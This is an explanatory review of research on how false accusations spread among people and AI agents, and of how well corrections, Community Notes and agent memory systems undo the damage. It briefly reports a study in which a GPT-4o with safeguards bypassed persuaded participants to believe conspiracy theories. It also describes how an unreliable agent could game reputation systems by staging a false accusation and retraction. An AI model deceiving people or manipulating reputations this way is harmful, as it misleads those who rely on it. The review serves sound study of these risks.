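If disagreement destroys cooperation, gossip can restore cooperation by bringing opinions back into line. In *A Mechanistic Model of Gossip, Reputations, and Cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) modelled two forms of gossip, in which agents either copy opinions from randomly chosen peers or consult a single source. They show that the two are mathematically equivalent once the parameters are adjusted, and derive the minimum amount of gossip that makes cooperation stable. That amount depends on the norm, how much the helper loses and the recipient gains, and how often agents make mistakes, including mistakes in passing gossip on.

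Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Opinion Synchronization*, found more generally that the stability of cooperation depends on how strongly agents' opinions are correlated, and that no cooperative norm is stable if the opinions are statistically independent. This is a problem for designers of reputation systems, because independent judgments give the best evidence about an accused agent, but agents that never align their judgments cannot sustain this kind of cooperation.

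Copying an opinion doesn't make it more accurate. In Pires and colleagues' version of peer gossip, randomly chosen agents repeatedly adopt other agents' opinions. After τ (tau) copyings per agent, the share of pairs that disagree falls to e^(−τ) of its starting value. Half of the resolved disagreements become shared good opinions and half become shared bad ones.

Suppose C is innocent and 80% of the network thinks well of it, while the other 20% have each mistakenly judged it to be bad. Averaged over many cases like C's, the opinions of two randomly chosen agents compare as follows.

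| Copyings per agent | Both think C good | Both think C bad | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 1 | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In every row, a randomly chosen agent has a 20% chance of thinking badly of C. Without gossip, one agent in five refuses to deal with C, whereas with unlimited gossip there is a one-in-five chance that every agent refuses. The expected number of wrongful refusals is the same, but gossip concentrates them on a few agents. The harm to those agents is much greater because an agent can carry on after losing a fifth of its partners but may not be able to after losing all of them.

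Over time, gossip can still reduce the total number of wrongful refusals. Under stern judging, unresolved disagreements would eventually lead half the network to refuse every innocent agent, and early agreement prevents this. But gossip harms the agents that the network wrongly agrees are bad. If everyone thinks C is bad, agents using stern judging will also think badly of any agent that helps C, so even an agent with doubts about C's reputation has a reason not to help.

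A single source that everyone consults carries the same risk, much like the hub of a star network. Gossip can also be biased, which Kawakatsu and colleagues found can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias. If agents pass on complaints more readily than praise, the chance that everyone turns against C rises above one in five.

### Finer and more tolerant judgments

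Agents can also reduce disagreement without copying one another. *Quantitative Assessment Can Stabilize Indirect Reciprocity under Imperfect Information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the labels good and bad with a numerical score, and agents help anyone whose score is above a threshold. A single misjudged act usually doesn't push a score below the threshold, so two observers can disagree about one act and still treat the agent the same way. The paper identifies four norms of this kind that withstand private and unreliable information.

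In *The Evolution of Private Reputations in Information-Abundant Landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024), each agent based its opinion on several observations and tolerated some bad behaviour, a method the paper summarises as "look twice, forgive once". Private opinions then came to agree because they were more accurate, without gossip or a central authority. When the rule for combining observations could also evolve, agents came to use several observations, though usually not all the information available, and to tolerate some bad behaviour.

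Tolerance lets more unreliable agents through. In the running example, refusing an agent only if two observations are both bad, instead of judging on one, cuts wrongful exclusions from 90 to 9 but raises wrongful inclusions from 40 to 64. The two observations must be separate, because hearing the same story twice adds no evidence.

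## How far and how fast do false claims spread?

A false report can make an innocent agent lose only the partners that receive the report. That number depends on how readily agents pass the report on and how soon they stop. The best measurements come from studies of people on social media, and researchers disagree about whether false claims spread further than true ones.

### New tellers per teller

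Suppose every agent that passes on an accusation tells ten others, and 8% of those listeners pass it on in turn. Each teller then produces 0.8 new tellers on average. If we call this number *R*, one original teller should lead to *R* more in the first round, *R*² in the second and so on. When *R* is below one, the expected total is

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

| Listeners who pass it on | *R* | Expected tellers in total |
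|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 9.5% | 0.95 | 20 |
| 12% | 1.2 | grows until few new listeners remain |

When each teller leads to close to one new teller on average, a small change in how readily agents share can greatly change how far a claim spreads. If the chance of sharing falls from 9.5% to 8%, the expected total falls from 20 tellers to five.

Even above the threshold, an accusation with a single teller often dies out by luck. If each teller produces a Poisson-distributed number of new tellers, with an average of 1.2, the chance of this is 69%. With five active tellers, the chance drops to 15%, because all five lines have to die out. With ten, it is about 2%. Slowing the first few tellers can therefore end an accusation, while the same effort later would barely reduce it.

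*R* helps determine how far an accusation spreads, but how fast it spreads also depends on the time between rounds. If the number of new tellers doubles each round, there will be about 1,000 in the tenth. Ten rounds take ten days if agents read their messages once a day, and 50 minutes if they read them every five minutes.

### Why a rumour misses some people

The Maki–Thompson model describes a rumour that ends because its tellers lose interest. It divides the population into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who pass it on; and stiflers, who know it but have stopped passing it on (*Moderate deviations for the Maki–Thompson rumour model*, 2026). Spreaders contact others at random. An ignorant who hears the rumour becomes a spreader, but a spreader who contacts someone who already knows it becomes a stifler. Sudbury proved that in a large population about 20.3% of people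 never hear the rumour (Duan, *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, 2020).

A counting argument gives the same figure. Let *x* be the share who never hear. Everyone else hears through one successful contact and later stops after one failed contact, so there are 2(1 − *x*) contacts per member of the population. If these contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is

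$$x=e^{-2(1-x)}$$

and the solution below 1 is 0.203.

Duan also studies tellers who stop only after *k* failed contacts. The 2 in the formula then becomes *k* + 1, so the share who never hear the claim falls to 6% for two failures and 2% for three. If tellers were this persistent, an accused agent would have very few potential partners who had not heard the accusation.

The model has no threshold of one, because the first tellers almost never meet anyone who already knows the rumour, so they keep spreading it. Even if only half of those who hear the rumour pass it on, it reaches 58% of the population. But the model assumes anyone can meet anyone, and it measures how many people hear a rumour, not how many believe it.

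### Facebook and Twitter

The two best-known studies of online rumours reached opposite conclusions about whether true or false rumours spread further. Both use "cascade" to mean an original post and all its reshares, regardless of why people shared it.

In *Rumor Cascades*, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014) traced rumours that Facebook users had identified by linking to Snopes, a fact-checking website. Starting from comments posted in July and August 2013, they found 16,672 photo cascades with about 62.5 million shares. False rumours made up 62% of the cascades and true ones 9%, but true rumours averaged 163 shares per upload, compared with 108 for false ones.

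Rumours could also return after months of near silence. One chain letter promised money because a particular month had five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. People updated the month as they copied it, but kept the false claim that this happens once every 823 years. An accusation that seems to have stopped spreading through a network could return in the same way.

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations to classify stories as true or false. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers controlled for differences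 between the accounts that first posted them, such as follower counts.

The researchers favoured novelty as the explanation for why false stories spread differently from true ones. They compared rumours with what users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days and found that false rumours were less familiar than true ones. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers did not claim to have shown that novelty caused the retweets. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, so automation did not explain the difference in spread.

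Other Twitter data also show false claims spreading faster or for longer. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content in Chile took two hours to engage 3,000 users, while true content took six. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, the average false cascade lasted about 150 hours, while the average true one lasted 72.

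In response to the Facebook result, Vosoughi and colleagues argued that the earlier study was smaller, ended before false news increased after 2013, and measured shares rather than speed or breadth. Their point about size is only partly fair, because the Facebook study had fewer cascades but its 62.5 million shares far exceed the roughly 4.5 million tweets in the Twitter study.

### Do false stories spread differently?

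*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) reanalysed the Twitter data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size. Almost all the differences in structure disappeared. False stories had produced larger cascades, and large cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they are about. This is consistent with people being more likely to pass on false stories but otherwise spreading true and false stories in the same way.

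A modest difference in sharing can produce much larger cascades. If a true story had an *R* of 0.5, it would have two tellers on average. Raising *R* by 70%, to 0.85, would increase that average to 6.7. These values are illustrative.

A platform probably can't identify a false accusation from the shape of its spread. Ugander told Stanford News (2021) that restraining well-connected accounts or flagging long chains of reshares would slow true and false news equally. The shapes are also uncertain. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that platforms such as Twitter credit every reshare to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who got a post from whom, and the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

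A more serious problem is that fact-checkers tend to choose claims that interest many people or seem dangerous, so a false claim that nobody noticed is unlikely to enter the data. To test for this selection bias, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check 13,240 cascades that the six organisations had not examined, and the results were nearly identical.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, chose posts differently and found the opposite result. They studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had chosen to check in the Birdwatch pilot programme. After adjustment for follower counts and other differences, tweets rated misleading received about 37% fewer retweets than the others. Few Twitter users could see the volunteers' notes, so the notes are unlikely to have caused the gap. However, only 872 of the tweets were rated not misleading,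 and accurate tweets that someone bothers to check may be unusually prominent. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same pattern after the programme expanded.

None of these samples represents all the claims that people make, so we can't tell from these studies whether a typical false accusation travels further than a typical true one. The studies do show that false claims can spread very widely without help from automated accounts.

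Ranking rules may contribute too. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the recommendation algorithm that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 and ran it in a simulation. The algorithm adds up a post's predicted likes, reposts, replies and other reactions, so many quick likes can make up for few replies. Among posts with the same total number of reactions, replies were 33% of reactions to posts linking to low-credibility websites and 46% for those linking to high-credibility ones.

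Changing the weights in the sum did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. It worked better to hold posts back until the algorithm predicted enough replies and quotations. The 2023 algorithm cannot explain how tweets spread from 2006 to 2017, though earlier ranking rules may have had similar effects. Holding posts back may fail against accusations, which can attract many replies. The smear on Microsoft's test platform drew 299 comments, so a rule that rewards replies might well have promoted it.

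### A false accusation after the Boston Marathon bombing

Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, went missing on 16 March 2013. A month later, two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon. On the afternoon of 18 April, the FBI released grainy photographs of two suspects. Within a few hours, several Twitter users, including a former classmate of Tripathi's, said one of the suspects looked like him. Users of the discussion site Reddit took up the idea.

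*Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs what happened next. For about six hours, only one to three tweets a minute linked Tripathi to the attack. At 2:43 a.m., a user wrote that Boston police had identified him as a suspect. Seven minutes later, another user attributed the same claim to a police radio scanner. Both tweets were false. Between 2:40 and 3:00, false tweets rose from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes.

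The accusation spread at a fairly steady rate for six hours, which suggests an *R* of about one, though some users may have noticed the resemblance independently. The supposed police identification apparently made people much more willing to pass the accusation on. The two tweets also named the same two suspects in almost the same words. The second user may have copied the first, though a reader might have thought that both had heard the same broadcast.

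Starbird and colleagues counted false and correcting tweets for this accusation and two other false rumours about the bombing.

| False rumour | False tweets | Correcting tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US government agents carried out or staged the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

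Corrections about Tripathi appeared later than the false tweets accusing him, but had begun to outnumber them before the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects at about 6:40. The false tweets nearly stopped within a few hours after that. Tripathi could not have defended himself, because he had died weeks before the bombing.

This accusation probably ended so quickly because the authorities could name someone else. An agent accused of poor work may not be cleared as quickly, because there may be no other culprit. The totals also overstate how well the corrections did, because they include posts about the lessons of the mistake, which users kept writing long after the accusation had faded. The counts are incomplete because data collection was limited and sometimes failed, and they do not show how many readers believed the accusation.

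### Spread among AI agents

The largest record of AI agents talking to one another comes from Moltbook. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched its first few weeks of posts for short phrases that at least two agents had used, and identified 10,323 cascades. Most phrases spread very little, but a few reached a great many agents. Cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so cascades became about 37 times rarer with each tenfold increase in minimum size.

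A shared phrase is weak evidence of copying, because agents built on the same language model may choose the same words independently. The study's results on repetition are also hard to reconcile. One analysis implies that an agent's chance of using a phrase rises from about 1% after one exposure to about 22% after 22 exposures. In another, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. The second result does not show that repetition discourages use, because agents that have seen a phrase many times without using it may be the ones least likely to use it.

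De Marzo and colleagues compared Moltbook with human sites. On Moltbook, a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. Large discussions become wider but not deeper, and the longest chain of replies is typically only three comments. A post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it has about ten times as many.

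These findings about timing and reply chains come from discussions with fewer than 100 comments. Larger discussions make up under 0.5% of posts but contain about 62% of all comments, and they would include a pile-on like the one on Microsoft's platform. De Marzo and colleagues also cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts. Some apparent spread between agents may therefore be one person using several accounts.

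*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research in which the top 10% of posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of upvotes. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding by Williams and Ferdinand that nearly all active agents became connected within a day but responded to one another much less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. An accusation on Moltbook might therefore reach more agents through one popular post than through a long chain of retellings. None of this research compared how far true and false claims spread.

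Experiments can make that comparison more directly because the researchers know which claims are false. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, up to 96% of honest agents accepted invented claims, and acceptance barely fell after the fabricators stopped. The way agents were connected affected how quickly the claims spread. But every agent could find the fabricators' articles through a shared search tool, and acceptance stayed high even when honest agents could not publish articles. Much of the spread may therefore have come directly from the fabricators.

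Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, tested four rumours in networks of 100 or more GPT-4o mini agents that had no search tool. The share of agents affected by a rumour ranged from 0% to 83%, depending on the rumour, the network and the agents' assigned personalities. All four rumours spread widely when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often.

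The agents usually rejected rumours about history or engineering but were more willing to believe that someone had found a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned more about the first two subjects in training. An agent would have learned even less about a stranger's conduct, so it might readily believe a false accusation. This is conjecture, since neither experiment tested accusations against other agents.

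### What may carry over from people to agents

Network shape probably affects the spread of false claims among programs as it does among people, because a well-connected agent can reach many others in either case. The effect of visible votes probably also extends to programs, since language models followed popularity counts in Hashemi and colleagues' music experiment.

It is less clear whether novelty and emotion affect agents the same way. Language models learn from human writing and might have picked up a preference for passing on surprising or disgusting stories, but none of these studies tested this. Hua and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook gossip much less than people on a Taiwanese forum, which is some evidence against a strong preference for scandal.

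Agents may also differ in when they stop repeating a claim. In the Maki–Thompson model, a spreader stops after finding that a listener already knows the rumour. An agent that keeps no record of its conversations could repeat an accusation indefinitely, while one that marks the task as done might stop after a single message. Commenting on Moltbook posts slows down much as it does among people, but this may be because the site shows agents newer posts, not because they lose interest. Showing agents old and new posts equally often would help to test this.

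Agents don't sleep, so their operators' settings determine how quickly an accusation can spread. Agents that check for messages every five minutes could complete 96 rounds in eight hours, while the people who might step in are asleep.

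## How much of the damage does a correction undo?

A correction is a later message saying that an earlier report was false. To undo the harm, it has to reach the agents that heard the report, change what they believe, and arrive before they act. Suppose a correction reaches 60% of the agents that heard a false accusation and removes 70% of the accusation's effect on each of them. It then removes 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%, of the total effect and leaves 58%. If the correction comes too late for a quarter of the agents it reaches, because they have already given the work to someone else, about 69% of the effect remains.

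Even a careful listener may keep some doubt about a stranger after a retraction, because a retraction can be false too. In the running example, one bad report raises the probability that the stranger is unreliable from 0.10 to 0.40. A listener that still gives the report a 30% chance of being true should lower its estimate to 0.19, which reverses 70% of the increase.

Repetition makes a correction weaker. In the earlier example, agent D heard the same story from A, B and C, treated it as three separate experiences and put the probability at 0.96. If A now retracts its complaint, D removes one factor of 6 from the odds, which lowers the probability only to 0.80, and D still refuses. D would return to 0.10 only if it knew that B and C had been repeating A.

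### Why people keep using a withdrawn claim

People tend to keep relying on a claim after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994) studied it with short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one withdrew this. Participants in such experiments often still mention the materials when asked why the fire spread so quickly. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that the effect appears even in people who demonstrably remember the correction or were warned beforehand that misinformation persists.

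One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a retraction leaves a gap in it. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Did he or didn't he?* that people may prefer a complete but wrong model to a correct one with its cause missing. Some experiments support this, since supplying another cause, such as arson, eliminated the effect. Another explanation is that people recall the claim without the correction, but this cannot fully explain the effect if people who remember the correction also show it.

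Some of these experiments involve an accused party. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a fictitious news report in which a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish, allegedly after a company dumped toxic chemicals. The report later says that nothing incriminates the company. Participants still agreed that the company had dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

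An agent blamed for a failed job is in a similar position, because the failure is still unexplained after the accuser withdraws the charge. Naming the real cause should therefore help to clear the agent. But if the accuser blames another innocent agent instead, the correction becomes a second false accusation.

### Why the meta-analyses seem to disagree

Estimates of the effect of corrections from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, range from very large to almost zero. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different groups. The correction effect, which measures how much a correction achieved, is the difference between people who heard a claim and its correction and people who heard only the claim. The persistence effect is the difference between people who heard both and people who heard neither, and it measures the claim's remaining influence after the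 correction.

Suppose average belief in an accusation is 10 out of 100 among people who never heard it, 50 among those who heard it, and 20 among those who also heard a correction. The correction effect is the 30-point drop from 50 to 20, and the persistence effect is the 10 points by which belief still exceeds that of people who never heard the accusation. A researcher could accurately report either that corrections work well or that misinformation still affects belief after a correction.

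Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, estimated a correction effect of *d* = 1.14 to 1.33, where *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to Unring the Bell*, found a correlation of *r* = 0.35, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.75. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, instead measured the effect that remained after correction, and found *r* = −0.05, or a *d* of about 0.10 in size, across 32 studies with 6,527 participants. These results are compatible if corrections remove most, but not all, of a claim's effect.

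How effective corrections appear depends on the comparison used. In 2023 Chan and Albarracin published a meta-analysis of corrections to claims about science. They gave persistence effects a negative sign and averaged them with correction effects. The result was close to zero, and they concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected to combining the two, as did a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. If a correction halves an accusation's effect from 40 points to 20, the correction effect is +20 and the persistence effect is −20. Their average is zero, although the correction undid half the damage.

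| Meta-analysis | Who is compared with people who heard the claim and its correction | Size of effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | people who heard only the claim | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Walter and Murphy | people who heard only the claim | about 0.75 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | people who never heard the claim | about 0.10 |
| Chan and Albarracin, science claims, corrections alone | people who heard only the claim | 0.39 |
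| Chan and Albarracin, science claims, combined | both groups, with opposite signs | 0.11 |

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer that they never suggested corrections had no effect, and that a score of zero meant as much persistence as correction. They combined the two partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Studies of correction may go unpublished when the correction fails, and studies of persistence when little misinformation persists. If so, the published averages overstate both the effect of corrections and how much misinformation persists after them.

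The useful figure for an accused agent is the share of the damage that a correction undoes. Calculating it requires all three groups in one experiment, which most of this literature lacks.

### What makes a correction stronger

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction was delayed. Corrections worked better when the source of the claim withdrew it. This suggests that an accuser's own retraction should carry more weight than a denial by the accused, since a guilty agent would also deny the claim.

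Detailed corrections also work better. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites evidence that refutations, which explain why a claim is wrong, work better than retractions, which only state that it is wrong. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, finds that corrections work best when they give a detailed reason. Short replies are much weaker. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) reports small effects in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and little evidence that adding a link to a fact-check helped.

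Under good conditions, a correction can undo all of the damage. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed talked participants into believing conspiracy theories. Participants then learned that it had misled them and read a rebuttal of each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. Few falsely accused agents can expect a correction like this one, which came immediately, admitted the deception and answered every claim.

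A correction's effect also depends on how long ago people saw it. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders, which made corrections easier to recall, significantly extended their effects. An announcement that an agent is innocent may therefore need repeating.

Repeating a correction is risky because each announcement also tells new listeners about the accusation. Ecker and colleagues (2020) tested this risk in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* by giving people corrections of claims they had not seen before. These people did not end up with stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. This kind of backfire appears to be rare, so fear of it is a poor reason to avoid publicizing a correction.

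### Do falsely accused people recover?

Most research on continued influence concerns events, such as the cause of a fire. Experiments on impressions of people more closely resemble the case of an accused agent, and their results are mixed.

In *Do False Allegations Persist?* (Ecker and Rodricks, 2020), participants read about a fictitious university student's behaviour, most of it neutral. Some also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument. Those who then received a retraction revised their impression of him completely.

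Mickelberg and colleagues made the accusation harder to correct by adding a detail that was consistent with it. About 300 people in each of three experiments read 27 statements about a man called John. In one experiment, the thirteenth statement was that John had kicked his dog hard in the head, and another was that he and his wife had taken the dog to be treated for a head injury. One group later read a retraction of the kick, a second read no retraction, and a third never read the accusation. Participants then rated how likable John was and answered questions that tested whether they still relied on the accusation.

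Because each experiment included all three groups, we can calculate the share of the damage that the retraction undid.

| Accusation against John | Loss of likability undone | Reliance on the accusation undone |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | about 80% | 94% |
| Kicked his dog | about 80% | 88% |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | all | 99% |

In both the dog and affair experiments, the retraction failed to restore about a fifth of the lost likability, but only the dog experiment produced statistically clear evidence of lasting harm. The kick had initially damaged John's likability about twice as much as the affair had, so the remaining fifth was easier to detect. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the result was inconclusive, compatible with either no lasting effect or a modest one. They suggest the true effect may be too small for studies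 of this size to detect reliably.

The effects of other accusations have lasted longer. Mickelberg and colleagues describe a study by Thorson in which a fictitious politician was falsely said to have taken donations from a convicted felon. The correction did not fully restore the politician's standing among supporters of the opposing party. In another study, people continued to judge a patient more negatively after a diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression was retracted. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (2024) found that people still rated falsely accused fictional candidates lower than unaccused ones, both immediately after a correction and up to two days later.

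A possible reason is that these accusations fitted what participants already believed about a group, such as rival politicians or people with a mental illness, whereas most people don't expect a typical student to slap his girlfriend. If this explanation is right, a retraction would help an agent less when its operator or underlying model already has a bad reputation. However, Mickelberg and colleagues' earlier experiments also added details that fitted the accusation and found no lasting effect, so fit alone may not be enough to make the damage last.

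These experiments measured liking, ratings and inferences, not whether participants would hire the accused person or trust them with money. There seems to be no published experiment on willingness to deal with someone after a retraction. A correction could affect dealings much more or much less than it affects liking. If a correction undoes 80% of the rise from 0.10 to 0.40, the probability that the agent is unreliable is still 0.16. A client that refuses only above 0.50, or even above 0.20, would deal with the agent as before. But a client that always picks the safest of several candidates would choose a rival at 0.10 every time, so in a competitive market the agent could lose all its work because of a small remaining doubt.

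Outside the laboratory, corrections also tend to miss some people and arrive late. In the experiments, every participant assigned to a retraction saw it, and the whole task in Mickelberg and colleagues' experiments took about eight minutes.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, adds corrections to posts that are already spreading. Volunteers propose a note on a post they consider misleading, and others rate the note. It appears beneath the post only if enough people with differing views find it helpful.

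Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, 6,757 of which received a visible note, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. For each post with a note, the researchers built a comparison from posts that had spread similarly until the note appeared but never got a visible note themselves. Over the next 48 hours, a note reduced further reposts by 46.1%, but total reposts by only 11.6%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

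The same calculation for faster and slower notes separates their persuasiveness from their timing.

| Time from post to note | Share of reposts still to come | Reduction in those reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | about 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | about 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | about 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | about 2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

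A note that took a day or two reduced later reposts by nearly the same percentage as one that appeared within 12 hours, but it reduced total reposts far less because most had already happened. The slowest notes were followed by 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than expected, so a very late correction may draw attention back to an old accusation. Posts in different rows may also differ in other ways, so speed may not explain all of the difference.

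An early note can also prevent reposts by people further down the chain. An experiment by X found that users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a post with a note. If each teller produces an average of 0.95 new tellers, cutting that number by 30% from the start would lower the expected total from 20 tellers to about three. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened chains of reposts more than the fall in total reposts would explain. The reason may be that notes have more effect on people who received the post through others than on the original poster's followers.

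Earlier studies of Community Notes conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one that found a 61% reduction in spread and a later analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. Timing may explain some of the difference, because a note can halve later sharing but barely change the total if most of the sharing happened before it appeared. X has sped up the system since 2023 and now automatically adds notes to other posts with the same image or link, so its notes may prevent more sharing today.

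Reposts and views do not measure belief, and a fall in reposts may mean only that people became reluctant to share the post publicly. Notes reduced new views by 13.5%, so many people still saw the claims, though with a correction attached. People who had read a post before its note appeared would have missed the correction unless they returned to the post or learned of the note some other way.

Among AI agents, a correction that takes 12 hours may arrive after the accusation has finished spreading. But a platform that logs which agents opened an accusation could send the correction to all of them, though it would not reach anyone who heard the story elsewhere.

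### Do language models discard withdrawn evidence?

No published experiment appears to test whether AI agents resume dealing with another agent after someone retracts a report about it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that withdraw facts, rules or opinions.

Language models can react too strongly to a retraction. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After each model answered, the researchers withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. The models correctly switched 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but they kept the original candidate only 46.7% of the time when it had the highest score and was therefore still the right choice. Many seem to have abandoned their choice because one reason for it was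 gone, even though another reason still supported it.

In a reputation system, overreacting to a retraction could cause wrongful inclusion. Suppose a stranger has three independent bad reports and one reporter retracts. The probability that the stranger is unreliable falls from 0.96 to 0.80, so a careful agent still refuses to deal with the stranger, but a model that overreacts might agree. An unreliable agent could exploit this by having an ally accuse it falsely and then retract, in the hope that listeners would also discard the honest complaints.

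Asking the models to write a brief reason before answering raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence improved results on such cases by only 3.2 percentage points on average across the study's four tasks. The models were fairly small, with downloadable weights and at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better. The pattern also varied by task. When the models had to track changing facts in a story, they did worse on cases where the answer should change.

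### What deletion does that a correction does not

In those tests, the model had the retraction in its context when it answered. An agent that works for weeks depends on stored notes, and it may retrieve an accusation without the correction.

Many memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid but keep it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems with pairs of company rules. For example, an old rule might let one reviewer approve a software release, while its replacement forbids this. Two systems gave the agent both rules, with the old one ranked first and no mark showing which was invalid. One of the two did this only after the researchers had switched off its default filter.

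| Safeguard | Agents followed the revoked rule |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that withholds revoked records | 0% |

The instruction did little because the agents could not identify which rule was out of date. Better models did not solve this: GPT-5.5 followed the old rule in a third of trials, while Grok-4-Fast, a cheaper model, did so in 15%. The cause differs from that in the human experiments, where people persisted although they remembered the correction, because here the system had a record of the correction that the agent was unaware of.

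A correction can also fail earlier, if the system receiving it doesn't record that it revokes anything. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change of rule as ordinary text, three of the five systems failed to record that the old rule had been revoked in all nine scenarios. The other two recorded it in four and six scenarios. A message such as "I was wrong about that supplier" may therefore be stored alongside the original accusation without cancelling it.

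Agents can also strengthen an accusation when they save it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had users make doubtful claims to personal assistants built on sixteen models, then asked related questions in a new chat. The assistants relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases if they had saved it and 35.6% if they had not. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a fact, and in 25.0% it omitted the source. The newest models relied on such claims less often, but saving one still more than doubled the rate, from 16.8% to 40.8%.

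The researchers then tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3, in two agent frameworks. When the user retracted the claim in conversation, later reliance on it fell from 36.3% to 33.6% in one framework and from 37.9% to 35.1% in the other. When the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, reliance fell further, to 30.3% and 31.6%, about the level in runs where the agent had saved nothing. The reductions look small partly because this model had saved the claim in less than a quarter of runs. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered reliance even more, but in a reputation system that instruction would also weaken accurate warnings.

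Correcting the original record may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. An agent that records a report that a supplier cheats might then note that the supplier is unreliable and remove it from a list of approved partners. Correcting only the first record would leave the supplier off the list. *PACMI* (2026) tests whether memory systems can find the conclusions and decisions that depended on a record when new evidence invalidates it.

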